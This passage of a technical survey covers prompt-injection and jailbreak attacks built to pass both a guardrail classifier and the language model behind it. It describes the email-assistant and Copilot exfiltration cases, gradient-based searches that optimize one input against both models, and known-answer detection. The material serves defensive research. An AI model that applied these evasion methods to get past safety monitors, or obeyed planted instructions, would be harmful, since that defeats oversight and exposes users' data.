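# Attacks that defeat a guardrail classifier and the language model behind it with one input

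## The guard, the target and the two conditions an attack must meet

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a database record, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. Many developers defend their applications by putting a second, usually smaller model in front of the first to screen incoming text. The screening model is the guard, and the model it protects is the target. An attack succeeds only if the same text gets past the guard and then makes the target do what the attacker wants.

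The attack works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any retrieved documents as one run of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology inherently does not distinguish instructions from data. It lists detecting injection attempts as one of several methods of trying to add this distinction. A guard is therefore a partial measure, and its value depends on how much it adds to the target's own resistance.

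### One email, from inbox to action

A user asks an email assistant to summarize the latest messages. The application fetches them, and one is from an attacker who wrote it to make the assistant send a message to an outside address. Before the target sees this email, the application passes its text to the guard, which computes a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator fixed in advance, the application blocks the email. Otherwise, the email goes unchanged into the target's prompt, next to the user's request and the other messages. The target may then ignore the attacker's text and write the summary, or it may call its email-sending tool and send the message to the outside address.

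In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) turned this situation into a public competition. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. An attempt counted only if the assistant retrieved the email, no guard flagged it, and the target called the tool with the right arguments.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product, failed in much the same way. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the vulnerability, which researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. The researchers worded an email as an ordinary request to its human recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions, and write internal data into the address of an image that the chat window loaded without a click. The attack also had to get round a filter on links and a restriction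 on outside domains, so passing the guard and steering the target were necessary but not enough. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real customers.

When the operator lowers the guard's threshold, the guard blocks more attacks but also more legitimate mail. The share of benign inputs it blocks is its false positive rate. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *DataSentinel* that operators may abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested each across the full range of thresholds. No detector reached an F1 score of 0.95 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct) while blocking at most 10% of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so the result does not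 estimate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

Studies also set the threshold at very different false positive rates. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to block fewer than 5% of benign emails. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) allowed their safeguards to refuse 15% of benign requests, a rate they call impractically high for most applications and therefore generous to the defender. An evasion rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at which it was measured.

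### Kinds of guard

Of the common guards, a small fine-tuned classifier takes the least compute to run. Developers take a pretrained text model of the BERT family (compact models that label text rather than continue it) and train it further on benign prompts mixed with known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three widely used open detectors (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard) as variations on this recipe. The second version of PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a typical target. Such a classifier is fast, but it usually classifies text without access to the user's request.

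A second option is to prompt a general language model to act as the judge. The operator describes what to look for, perhaps with a few worked examples, and asks for a yes or no. McKenzie and colleagues did this with Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and found that it blocked harmful requests better than ShieldGemma, a safety classifier fine-tuned from the same base model. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the emails that had triggered the tool in the first phase of the email competition. Their judge flagged 99.4% of them, while two versions of a production text classifier flagged 60% and 68%. The judge costs much more to run, which matters when every incoming document has to pass through it.

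The third kind of guard is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. TaskTracker, the probe in the competition, compares the activations before and after the model reads the external data to find signs that the task has drifted. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) examines probes on the target's own activations, which can give a score after the target has read the prompt but before it writes a word or calls a tool. These probes require access to the target's internals, so an operator who rents the target through an interface that returns only text can't use them. A probe can also use the activations of a stand-in model. The TaskTracker versions that Abdelnabi and colleagues list all use Microsoft's Phi models, although the target in many rounds was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

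Guards, except for probes on the target itself, tend to be weaker models than the ones they protect, because each check adds delay and expense. McKenzie and colleagues required every safeguard in their experiments to be smaller than the target. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) adds that guards typically take in much less text at a time. Some operators use another classifier to inspect the target's output, which gives the attacker one more condition to meet.

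### Injection and jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, for instance instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes indirect prompt injection as the work of a third party who controls some resource the model reads, and who often harms the model's primary user. *DriftNet* (2026) draws the line by channel: the planted instruction arrives in what an agent retrieves and never in the user's request. (NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the attacker prompts the model in person. That usage overlaps with jailbreaking, and here prompt injection always means text planted in data.)

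A jailbreak is usually a request for something objectionable in itself, so a guard can look for the subject matter. An injection may be a request for a calendar entry or a short email, which is ordinary except that the user never asked for it. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful injections were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intent to override the user, so detectors could not flag them out of context without also blocking much benign text. Jailbreak experiments that put a guard and a target in series still show how such a pipeline fails, but their success rates do not apply to injections.

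### Evasion, hijack and joint success

Write $x$ for the attacker's text, $s(x)$ for the guard's score and $\tau$ for the threshold. Write $u$ for the user's request, $f(u,x)$ for what the target produces when it receives the request together with the text, and $y_a$ for an output that accomplishes the attacker's task. Then:

- Evasion: $s(x) < \tau$. The guard labels a malicious input as benign.
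- Hijack: $f(u,x) = y_a$. The target carries out the attacker's task.
- Joint success: $s(x) < \tau$ and $f(u,x) = y_a$, for the same $x$.

The equals sign covers more than exact matches. Liu and colleagues, whose notation for the hijack this follows, accept any output with the same meaning as the one the attacker wanted. The email competition checked mechanically for a tool call with the right address and content. Elsewhere, deciding whether an attack succeeded takes judgement. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* counts an attack as successful only if the response visibly complies with the injection, and excludes responses that quote it, translate it or warn the user about it.

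Hijack also has to be defined for emails that the guard blocks. The target never receives these emails, so the question is whether they would have hijacked it if it had. Measuring whether the two failures tend to occur together therefore requires running the target on the blocked emails too, which many evaluations skip.

Evasion alone is the easiest result to measure and to misread. Shire and Kim define success strictly as evasion because they wanted to study the filter by itself, and whether an input that gets through does any harm depends on the target, its training and the application. Hackett and colleagues also count only evasion in their attacks on named detectors. This is a reasonable way to test a filter, but text can evade a guard by being so garbled or mild that no target would act on it. *DriftNet* notes that an agent may also recognise a planted instruction and resist it, so that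 the injection stays in the record but the agent's behaviour doesn't change. *Prompt Overflow* makes bypassing the guard only the first of two conditions for a successful attack.

### Whether the two failures go together

For injections drawn from some collection, the chance of joint success is

$$P(\text{joint}) = P(\text{evasion}) \times P(\text{hijack} \mid \text{evasion}).$$

The second factor is the share of attacks that the target obeys *among those that the guard lets through*. It can be very different from the share that the target obeys overall. Lift measures the difference:

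$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{joint})}{P(\text{evasion}) \times P(\text{hijack})} = \frac{P(\text{hijack} \mid \text{evasion})}{P(\text{hijack})}.$$

A lift of 1 means that the two failures are independent, so knowing that an email fooled the guard doesn't help predict whether it would fool the target. If the lift is above 1, an email that fools the guard is more likely than the average email to fool the target, and if it is below 1, less likely.

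In an invented example, someone sends 1,000 injections. The guard passes 100 of them, so the evasion rate is 10%. The target would obey 200 of the 1,000 with no guard in front of it, so the hijack rate is 20%. These two rates don't determine how many injections would both pass the guard and hijack the target.

| Invented case | Passed by the guard | Target would obey | Both | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
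| Failures are independent | 100 | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| The same texts tend to fool both models | 100 | 200 | 60 | 3 |
| Disguise that fools the guard also confuses the target | 100 | 200 | 5 | 0.25 |

An engineer who multiplied 10% by 20% would expect 20 successful attacks. The middle row has three times as many, and the last row has a quarter as many. At worst, all 100 emails that pass the guard would also defeat the target, and the lift would be 5.

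Lift measures the dependence between the two conditions, so a low lift doesn't mean the system is safe. A worse guard that passed 400 of the emails, with a lift of exactly 1, would let through 80 successful attacks, more than in any row of the table. A lift figure also applies only to the collection of attacks and the pair of models used to measure it. If an attacker starts writing emails with both models in mind, the old figure no longer applies.

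In practice, lift could plausibly be above or below 1. NIST warns that detection systems "may have correlated failures" with the models they monitor, which would push lift above 1. In the first phase of the email competition, however, it was below 1. The guards missed about 180,000 retrieved emails, and the target called the tool in 7,200 of those cases, or 4%. The guards flagged about 183,000, and the target called the tool in 34,000 of those cases, or nearly 19%. Across both groups, lift was about 0.35, or about 0.25 if we count only calls with the correct address and content. Abdelnabi and colleagues read this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal, because the blunt emails that got the target to call the tool were also the ones that guards recognised.

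I would not lean on those ratios too hard, one might say, and the arithmetic gives good reason.

The totals pool two targets, four retrieval set-ups and five defences. The two groups together account for nearly all the retrieved emails, so they seem to include the rounds whose only defence was spotlighting, a way of marking untrusted text inside the prompt. Those rounds had no guard, and their targets were harder to steer, which by itself would lower the hijack rate among undetected emails. The figures show that lift can fall below 1 in a realistic setting, but they do not give the lift for any one guard and target.

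### Many attempts

Even if the joint success rate for one email is low, an attacker can raise the overall chance of success by sending more. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. At the 2% rate from the independent case above, the chance over 200 attempts is $1-0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. At 0.5%, the rate in the last row of the table, it is still about 63%.

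The competition's success rates differ widely depending on whether they are counted by submission or by team. Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions met every condition. But in the set-up where the attacker had to extract a profit figure from another email, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded when the text classifier was the only defence. The share was 32% with the language-model judge and 17% with all the defences combined.

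Real attempts, however, are not independent. Twenty rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, and a team that learns from its failures gets better as it goes. Teams that beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been close to 89. Evidently some teams and set-ups needed far fewer submissions than others, which a single per-attempt success rate does not show. A reported success rate also depends on what the study counts as one attack. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, give one of their methods 40 tries at each harmful request and count the request as a success if any try works.

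### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access to scores, the attacker submits inputs and reads the numbers behind each decision, and so can see that an edit helped if it lowered a blocked email's score from 0.97 to 0.80. With access only to labels, the attacker sees only that both versions were blocked. An attacker who plants text and waits may have no access at all, which would be a fourth level.

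These levels apply to the guard and the target separately. Anyone can download an open detector and study its weights, even when the target behind it is proprietary. McKenzie and colleagues also ask whether the attacker can tell which component rejected an input, a question that arises only in pipelines. They report that the interface to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed this, and that an attacker could infer it from side channels for OpenAI's GPT-5. With this information, the attacker knows whether to work on disguising the input from the guard or on persuading the target.

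An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Tests differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows and can do. Shire and Kim use a fixed set of attacks and give the attacker no feedback. *Prompt Overflow* allows a limited number of queries that return only "allow" or "block". Liu and colleagues grant white-box access to everything except a secret key. Participants in the email competition knew how the defences worked and learned which conditions each submission had met, but never saw the target's output, the system prompt or the exact name of the tool. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares two attackers. The "realistic" one knows neither the agent nor its defence and cannot watch it run. The adaptive one knows both, knows the user's task, and sees the defence's feedback.

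The realistic attacker in *AttriGuard* resembles someone who plants text in a web page that an assistant running in the victim's account will read. Reddy and Gujral note that only authenticated members of the organisation can query Copilot, while outsiders can only send it content. Such an attacker does not know what the user will ask, when the assistant will fetch the text, or what else will be in the prompt. If nothing happens, the attacker cannot tell whether the guard blocked the text, the target ignored it, or nobody opened the page. Often the attacker gets a signal only when the attack succeeds, for example when a request carrying the stolen data arrives at the attacker's server.

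The attacker can still practise on a subscription to the same product, or on a downloaded guard paired with a similar open model. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that an input made against one model also works on another. Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences against attackers who know the design and have ample computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of the attacker. Success rates from such tests measure what a determined and well-informed attacker can do, and usually overstate what a stranger can achieve with one blind email.

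## Optimizing one input against two models at once

The problem of fooling two models at once arose in image recognition before language models had guardrail classifiers. Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph. Defenders responded by adding a detector, a second model meant to spot altered images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors, some of which worked well against an attacker who ignored them. They then defeated all ten with new attack objectives that took each detector into account.

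Where the detector was itself a neural network, they merged it with the classifier. If the classifier has $N$ classes, the merged model has $N+1$, and the extra class means "altered". Its score is

$$(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z_F(x)_i,$$

where $Z_F(x)_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$ and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's raw score, which is positive when the detector fires. A positive $Z_D$ lifts the extra class above all the ordinary ones (as long as the classifier's top score is positive). So if the merged model outputs the class that the attacker wanted, the classifier has made the mistake and the detector has stayed silent. An ordinary attack on a single classifier then does the whole job.

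Attackers can treat a guard and a target as one function to minimize. The search is harder for text than for images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a word can only be swapped for another word.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual way to search over text when the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker appends filler tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary, to a request. The attacker then replaces them one at a time, looking for a string that makes the model begin its output in a particular way. For a jailbreak, the attacker usually wants the model to begin by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun this way tends to continue.

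Write $y^*$ for the desired opening. GCG minimizes $-\log p(y^* \mid u, x)$, which is near zero when the model is almost certain to begin with $y^*$ and grows as that becomes less likely. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at every position in the string. This gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would lower the loss.
2. Keep the most promising replacements at each position.
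3. Draw a random batch of single-token swaps from that pool and compute the true loss for each.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start again.

The attacker uses the gradient only to shorten the list of token swaps to test. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are over 2.5 million possible single swaps, and the attacker can practically test only a few hundred. Derya and Sunar (2026) allow 600 rounds for each harmful request in *Revisiting JBShield*.

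Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to prompt injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* by changing $y^*$, the desired opening of the model's response. Their $y^*$ is the start of a call to the attacker's tool or, for an agent that writes out its reasoning first, a sentence announcing that it will use that tool. The optimized string sits next to the injected instruction inside an email or a review. The loss also depends on the user's request, so the attacker has to know or guess what the user will ask.

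### The combined loss

GCG as described so far ignores the guard. To include it, the attacker replaces the loss with a weighted sum:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{guard}}.$$

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Zhan and colleagues use it too, but swap the names of the two weights.

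$L_{\text{target}}$ is the GCG loss above. If it is 0.4, the probability that the target's response begins with $y^*$ is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%. At a loss of 2.5, the probability is 8%.

$L_{\text{guard}}$ measures how far the guard is from calling the input benign. If the guard's score $s(x)$ is a probability, a natural choice is $-\log(1-s(x))$. A guard loss of 3.0 then corresponds to a score of 0.95, and a guard loss of 0.1 to a score just under 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the input passes when the guard loss is below about 0.69.

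The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the attacker ignores the guard, and at 1 the attacker ignores the target.

Suppose one round of the search produces three candidates. The last three columns give the combined loss at different weights, with the winner in bold. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Target loss | Guard loss | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 3.0 | **0.66** | 1.70 | 2.74 |
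| B | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.26 | 1.30 | **0.34** |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.87 | **0.75** | 0.63 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the search keeps C, with a loss of 0.75, although A is better against the target and B is better against the guard. A would probably hijack the target, but the guard scores it at 0.95 and blocks it. B passes the guard easily, but the target would most likely ignore it. The guard scores C at 0.45, just under the threshold, and the target begins its response with the desired opening about 41% of the time.

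Defenders can use such an objective too: Liu and colleagues trained DataSentinel against a simulated attacker who minimizes one.

### Why the search is hard

The table shows one difficulty, the choice of $\lambda$. The search keeps C when $\lambda$ is between roughly 0.17 and 0.76. Below that range it keeps A, and above it B, and neither would work. The attacker doesn't know the useful range in advance, and $\lambda = 0.5$ doesn't mean the two models count equally. The target loss sums one term per token of $y^*$, so it grows with a longer opening, while the guard loss comes from a single score. Zhang and colleagues tried different weights for each guard they attacked and settled on 0.1 for most and 0.05 for one.

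Another problem is that the search is still rewarded for lowering the guard loss after an input has passed the guard. In the example, a candidate D with a target loss of 1.05 and a guard loss of 0.2 would have a combined loss of 0.625 at $\lambda = 0.5$, so it would beat C. But C had already passed the guard, and D is less likely to hijack the target. Choosing D gains only a margin of safety that the attacker may not need, though an attacker who doesn't know the exact threshold may want it. A common remedy is a guard loss that is zero whenever the input is safely below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues use one against SaP, a guard that treats a region of the target's activation space as safe. Their loss is zero anywhere inside that region.

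The gradients can also conflict. A swap that makes an injected command clearer to the target may also make it look more like the commands in the guard's training data. The two effects partly cancel in the combined gradient, so the swap may never reach the shortlist. How often this happens depends on what the guard measures. HiddenDetect, another guard that Zhang and colleagues attacked, flags a prompt when the target's activations resemble those that accompany a refusal. Moving the activations away from refusal lowers the guard's score and also makes the target less likely to refuse, so the attacker's two aims largely coincide.

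A BERT-style guard and the target usually split text into tokens with different tokenizers, so a single-token swap for the target may change several of the guard's tokens or move the boundaries between them. The two gradients then refer to different lists of possible swaps, and the attacker can't add them. The attacker has to draw the shortlist from one model at a time, but can still turn each candidate back into plain text and give it to both models, as in step 4.

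A low loss doesn't guarantee a hijack. Zhan and colleagues measured how often the agent's output began with the exact opening they had optimized for and how often the attack worked. One of their methods had the lowest rate of exact matches but still a high success rate, because the agent often wrote a close variant of the opening and then called the attacker's tool anyway. The attack on an agent fine-tuned to resist injections produced many exact matches but succeeded less often than the other GCG attacks.

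### Constraints, alternation and separate parts

Instead of adding the losses, the attacker can treat one model as a constraint and minimize $L_{\text{target}}$ among inputs with $s(x) < \tau$. In the example, this rules out A and ranks C above B and D, as the attacker wants. It also removes the need to choose $\lambda$. But an injection often starts well above the threshold, and if every candidate in the first round violates the constraint, the search cannot rank them. Until a candidate satisfies the constraint, the search needs some measure of progress against the guard.

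*DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) instead minimizes the guard's score, subject to two constraints: a judge must rate the harmfulness of the target's answer at 0.7 or more, and the attacker must stay within a query limit. Taken literally, this objective would keep pushing the guard's score down after the prompt had already passed. The actual procedure is closer to alternating between a gradient step that lowers the guard's score and one that makes the target more likely to agree and less likely to refuse.

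Alternation also solves the tokenizer problem, since each step uses the gradient of only one model. Zhan and colleagues minimize the weighted sum when the agent and the detector share a tokenizer, and otherwise switch between the two losses after every step. However, a step for the target can undo the previous step for the guard. The attacker also still has to weight the two losses, through the number and size of the steps for each model instead of through $\lambda$.

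A different approach gives each model its own part of the input. An early example is *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024), which attacks systems where the guard reads the target's output. *PRP* first searches for a string that makes the guard accept harmful text that follows it. An attacker can't write directly in the target's output, so *PRP* adds a second part to the prompt that gets the target to begin its answer with that string and then give the harmful content.

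With separate parts, the attacker can work on one model at a time and reuse a part that works. McKenzie and colleagues assembled their STACK attack this way, one component at a time. The method suits an output guard because the guard never sees the prompt. An input guard, however, reads the part written for the target, and the target reads the part written for the guard. Each part can then interfere with the other, so the attacker may again have to optimize against both models at once. Huang and colleagues report that guards still intercepted many prompts made with earlier methods said to bypass them, including *PRP*.

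Zhan and colleagues used two separate strings against a defence that rewrites incoming text before the agent reads it. They optimized the first string to hijack the agent. Because rewording normally destroys an optimized string, they then optimized the second to make the rewriting model reproduce the first string and the injected instruction. As with a guard, the attack has to get through one model intact to reach another, although the rewriting model never decides whether to block anything.

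### Injections against guarded agents

Only one of the four studies that tested such attacks, by Zhan and colleagues, covered prompt injection. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool contains instructions for an agent to harm the user directly or steal the user's data. They tested two agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, small open models that were already old when the study appeared. The attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defence.

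Protect AI's fine-tuned classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, was the guard closest to those in commercial use. It flagged 61% of the original injections. After the alternating search, it flagged 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent. A second guard was the agent's own underlying model, prompted to answer yes or no. This setup allowed Zhan and colleagues to use the weighted sum. The second guard's detection rate on the Vicuna agent fell from 34% to 0%.

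They counted an attack on the agent behind the classifier as a success only if the classifier did not flag it and the agent called the attacker's tool. For data theft, the agent had to make two calls, one to fetch the data and one to send it out. By this standard, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence tested, on both agents.

The Llama agent's result is more informative because that agent carried out only 9% of the original injections even with no defence. If optimization had only hidden those injections from the classifier, joint success could not have risen above 9%. It rose above 50%, so most of the gain came from overcoming the agent's own resistance. An operator who had measured the undefended agent at 9% and then added a detector would have greatly underestimated the risk from an attacker with white-box access.

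Zhan and colleagues say they did not assess how the defences affect normal use, so the false positive rate at the 0.5 threshold is unknown.

### A guard the attacker can only query

An attacker is unlikely to have white-box access to both models when the target is a commercial service. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the guard and the target only a limited number of times, and sees only the guard's score and the target's answer. They optimize the input on models that the attacker controls. A local language model stands in for the target, and the stand-in for the guard is either an open guard such as Llama Guard 3 or a small proxy that they train to reproduce the real guard's scores. The attack relies on the optimized input transferring to the real guard and target.

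Huang and colleagues start the search from a prompt written by a language model instead of from filler tokens. They give the model the harmful answer they want and ask it to infer a prompt that could have led to it. The inferred prompt tends to be milder than the original request, which helps it get past the guard. The target model may still refuse it, so they then adjust the prompt with gradient steps.

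The paper reports evasion and joint success separately, so it measured hijack as well. Against GPT-4 behind Llama Guard 3, joint success averaged 93.67%, with 1.77 queries per success. The best earlier attack reached 88.33% on the same pair. The new method's clever starting prompt may account for some of the gain of about five percentage points. The low query count is perhaps more useful to an attacker than this gain, because repeated similar requests can lead a provider to cut off access. But the count is for a single harmful request, and an attacker who trains a proxy must first query the real guard to collect its scores.

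These attacks are jailbreaks, so the 93.67% figure does not carry over to injection detectors. Huang and colleagues also built a guard that combines the outputs of five other guards. It lowered the evasion rate by an average of 15.33% compared with Llama Guard 3, but this figure covers only the guard, not the language model behind it.

### Guards that read the target's activations

Zhang and colleagues attacked four guards that use the target's internals: HiddenDetect and SaP, both described above; HSF, a small classifier on the activations of the target's last layer; and GradSafe, which examines the target's gradients. These guards are convenient for an attacker with white-box access because they share the target's tokenizer and most of its computation. Each guard had a threshold meant to block 5% of benign prompts. The attack used GCG with the combined loss and a separate $L_{\text{guard}}$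 for each guard.

The table includes MTK, the guard that Zhang and colleagues propose. "Joint" is their estimate of the share of attempts that jailbreak the target undetected.

| Guard | Llama 2: jailbroken | Detected | Joint | Vicuna: jailbroken | Detected | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 78% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 62% | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 48% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
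| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 50% | 81% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 72% | 76% | 17% | 88% | 85% | 13% |

They measured hijack and evasion, but did not count how often both happened for the same prompt. Instead, they multiplied the jailbreak rate by the share of prompts that the guard missed, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent (a lift of 1). The detection rate must include failed jailbreaks, because it was 100% in some runs where no prompt jailbroke the target. The product may therefore differ from the true rate at which prompts did both.

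This makes no difference for the first four guards on Vicuna, since they caught almost nothing. For HSF on Llama 2, the target complied with 67% of the prompts and the guard missed 72%, so the share that beat both could be anywhere from 39% to 67%. For MTK on Llama 2, that share could be anywhere from 0 to 24%. Even at 24%, MTK did much better than the others.

MTK compares a prompt with a bank of benign and malicious examples at every layer of the target, and records how high the closest benign examples rank among all the prompt's neighbours. Because this ranking has no usable gradient, Zhang and colleagues attacked it with substitute losses that pull the activations towards benign examples. With one substitute, raising $\lambda$, the weight on evasion, from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the jailbreak rate on Llama 2 from 75% to zero and increased detection from 75% to 100%. With another, a weight of 0.9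 brought detection down to 29%, but only 21% of the prompts still jailbroke the target.

The highest joint rate Zhang and colleagues calculated for any of these attacks was 19%. This may mean that MTK is hard to fool, or that the substitutes poorly approximated what it measures. They acknowledge that a stronger attack could keep a jailbreak's activations close to benign ones through the whole network. They also chose the weight in each case by jailbreak rate rather than joint success, so the figures for the other four guards may be lower than an attacker could achieve.

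### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

Derya and Sunar studied one guard, JBShield, more closely. It also reads the target's activations, and it computes a toxic score, which is high when a prompt resembles harmful requests, and a jailbreak score, which is high when the prompt resembles known jailbreaks. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported that no GCG-based attack succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B, including attacks adapted to the guard, but they did not describe the adapted loss in detail.

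Derya and Sunar counted an attack as successful only if the target gave an unsafe answer and the guard did not flag the prompt, so all their success rates are joint rates. They began with a loss that ignored the guard, called Directional-GCG. It moves the target's activations away from a direction associated with refusal, which researchers estimate from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The search found strings for 98 of 100 harmful requests. The jailbreak score exceeded its threshold on all 98 and the toxic score on 91, and only six attacks succeeded.

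Next they used Joint-GCG, which optimizes only against the guard, despite its name. It combines the guard's two scores and has no term for the target's answer. It stops as soon as the guard no longer flags the prompt, which a drop in either score can cause. The table converts their percentages into counts out of 100 requests.

| Weight on toxic score | Weight on jailbreak score | Strings found | Toxic score below threshold | Jailbreak score below threshold | Joint successes |
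|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 8 | 92 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 27 | 71 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 82 | 81 | 0 | 33 |
| 1 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 0 | 47 |

Optimizing both scores worked less well than optimizing the toxic score alone. Derya and Sunar describe this as interference, where a swap that lowers one score tends to raise the other. Judging by the counts, another reason may be that the jailbreak score is easy to lower, but getting past JBShield this way doesn't make the target produce anything harmful. In the first row, the evasion rate is 100%, but no attack succeeded. With equal weights, most searches stopped after lowering the jailbreak score. Where the toxic score dropped instead, roughly half the strings succeeded in most settings.

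Derya and Sunar also plot a run that targeted only the toxic score, in which that score falls but stays above its threshold. This agrees with the last row only if the run used one of the six requests for which the search found no string.

Their final attack, JB-GCG, moves the activations away from refusal and also penalizes the square of the toxic score. Squaring makes the penalty's gradient shrink to zero as the score approaches zero, so the search can focus on the target once the guard loss no longer matters. In the best setting, the joint success rate was 53.4%, against 50% for the best version of Joint-GCG, and Derya and Sunar conclude that an attack needs a term for each model. But these percentages are shares of the strings found, and JB-GCG found fewer. It succeeded on 47 of 100 requests, the same number as Joint-GCG with the toxic score alone. For this guard, lowering the toxic score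 seems to account for most of the success against both models.

JBShield can also adjust the target's activations instead of blocking the prompt. With this turned on, the best rate for JB-GCG fell to 30.7%.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction for each of the last five tokens at three layers, which gives 15 numbers. RTV flags a prompt if these numbers are unlike those of both ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones. It lets plainly harmful requests through, on the assumption that the target will refuse them. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, RTV detected all 164 JB-GCG prompts.

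A new attacker had full knowledge of RTV and used a loss with terms for both models. The stronger of its two versions succeeded on 7% of requests and averaged 514.5 rounds, 13 times the 39.6 that JB-GCG needed against JBShield. It still overcame refusal on about 95% of prompts. Evading RTV was harder because, to stop the target from refusing, the attacker must remove an alignment at layer 18 that harmless prompts have. The few successes took 181 rounds on average, which suggests that a larger budget would not have helped much.

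That result holds for one 8-billion-parameter model and for strings that GCG finds. RTV did much worse on PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in ordinary prose until the target complies. RTV missed 42% of those prompts, even though PAIR uses no gradients and was not adapted to RTV.

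## Inputs that the guard and the target obey differently

The attacks described so far mostly search for an input token by token, using the models' weights. If the guard is itself a language model, a few plain sentences may be enough, because the guard, like the target, is open to prompt injection. For example, instructions in a suspicious email can change its answer. A small classifier can't carry out instructions, although wording can still change its score.

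Such instructions sometimes have little effect. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a defence for multi-agent systems in which a language model reconstructs how untrusted text has spread. Text aimed at that model raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to between 14.1% and 15.4%. The test covered only three kinds of text, and false claims of authorization worked best.

Other defences deliberately use a language model's tendency to obey instructions in the text it reads. They let a model obey the suspicious text in a test run and check what it does. To get past this check, the attacker needs text that has a harmless effect in the test but a malicious one in the target's prompt.

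### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection, which Liu and colleagues trace to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima, gives the guard a trivial job and checks whether the untrusted text distracts it:

1. The defender picks a random string, the secret key. Published versions use seven letters.
2. The defender writes a detection instruction, which tells the guard to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
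3. The application appends the untrusted text to this instruction and sends both to the guard.
4. If the guard's output contains the key, the application passes the text to the target. If the key is missing, it treats the text as contaminated and blocks it.

Write $g$ for the guard, $k$ for the key, $s_d(k)$ for the detection instruction and $\|$ for joining two texts. The application blocks $x$ when

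$$k \notin g(s_d(k)\,\|\,x).$$

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a film review. The guard repeated the key when given only the review. When they added an injected request to label the sentiment of another sentence, the guard answered "negative". The key was missing from that answer, which revealed the injection. An attacker can't realistically guess the key, which is one of about 8 billion possible strings of seven capital letters.

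Known-answer detection needs a guard that is easy to hijack, because a model that resists injections would repeat the key every time and detect none of them. An ordinary language model is hijacked by some injections but not others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the method with an untuned model blocked up to 10% of clean inputs and missed up to 21% of injections made with one optimization method.

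### Training the guard to be easier to hijack

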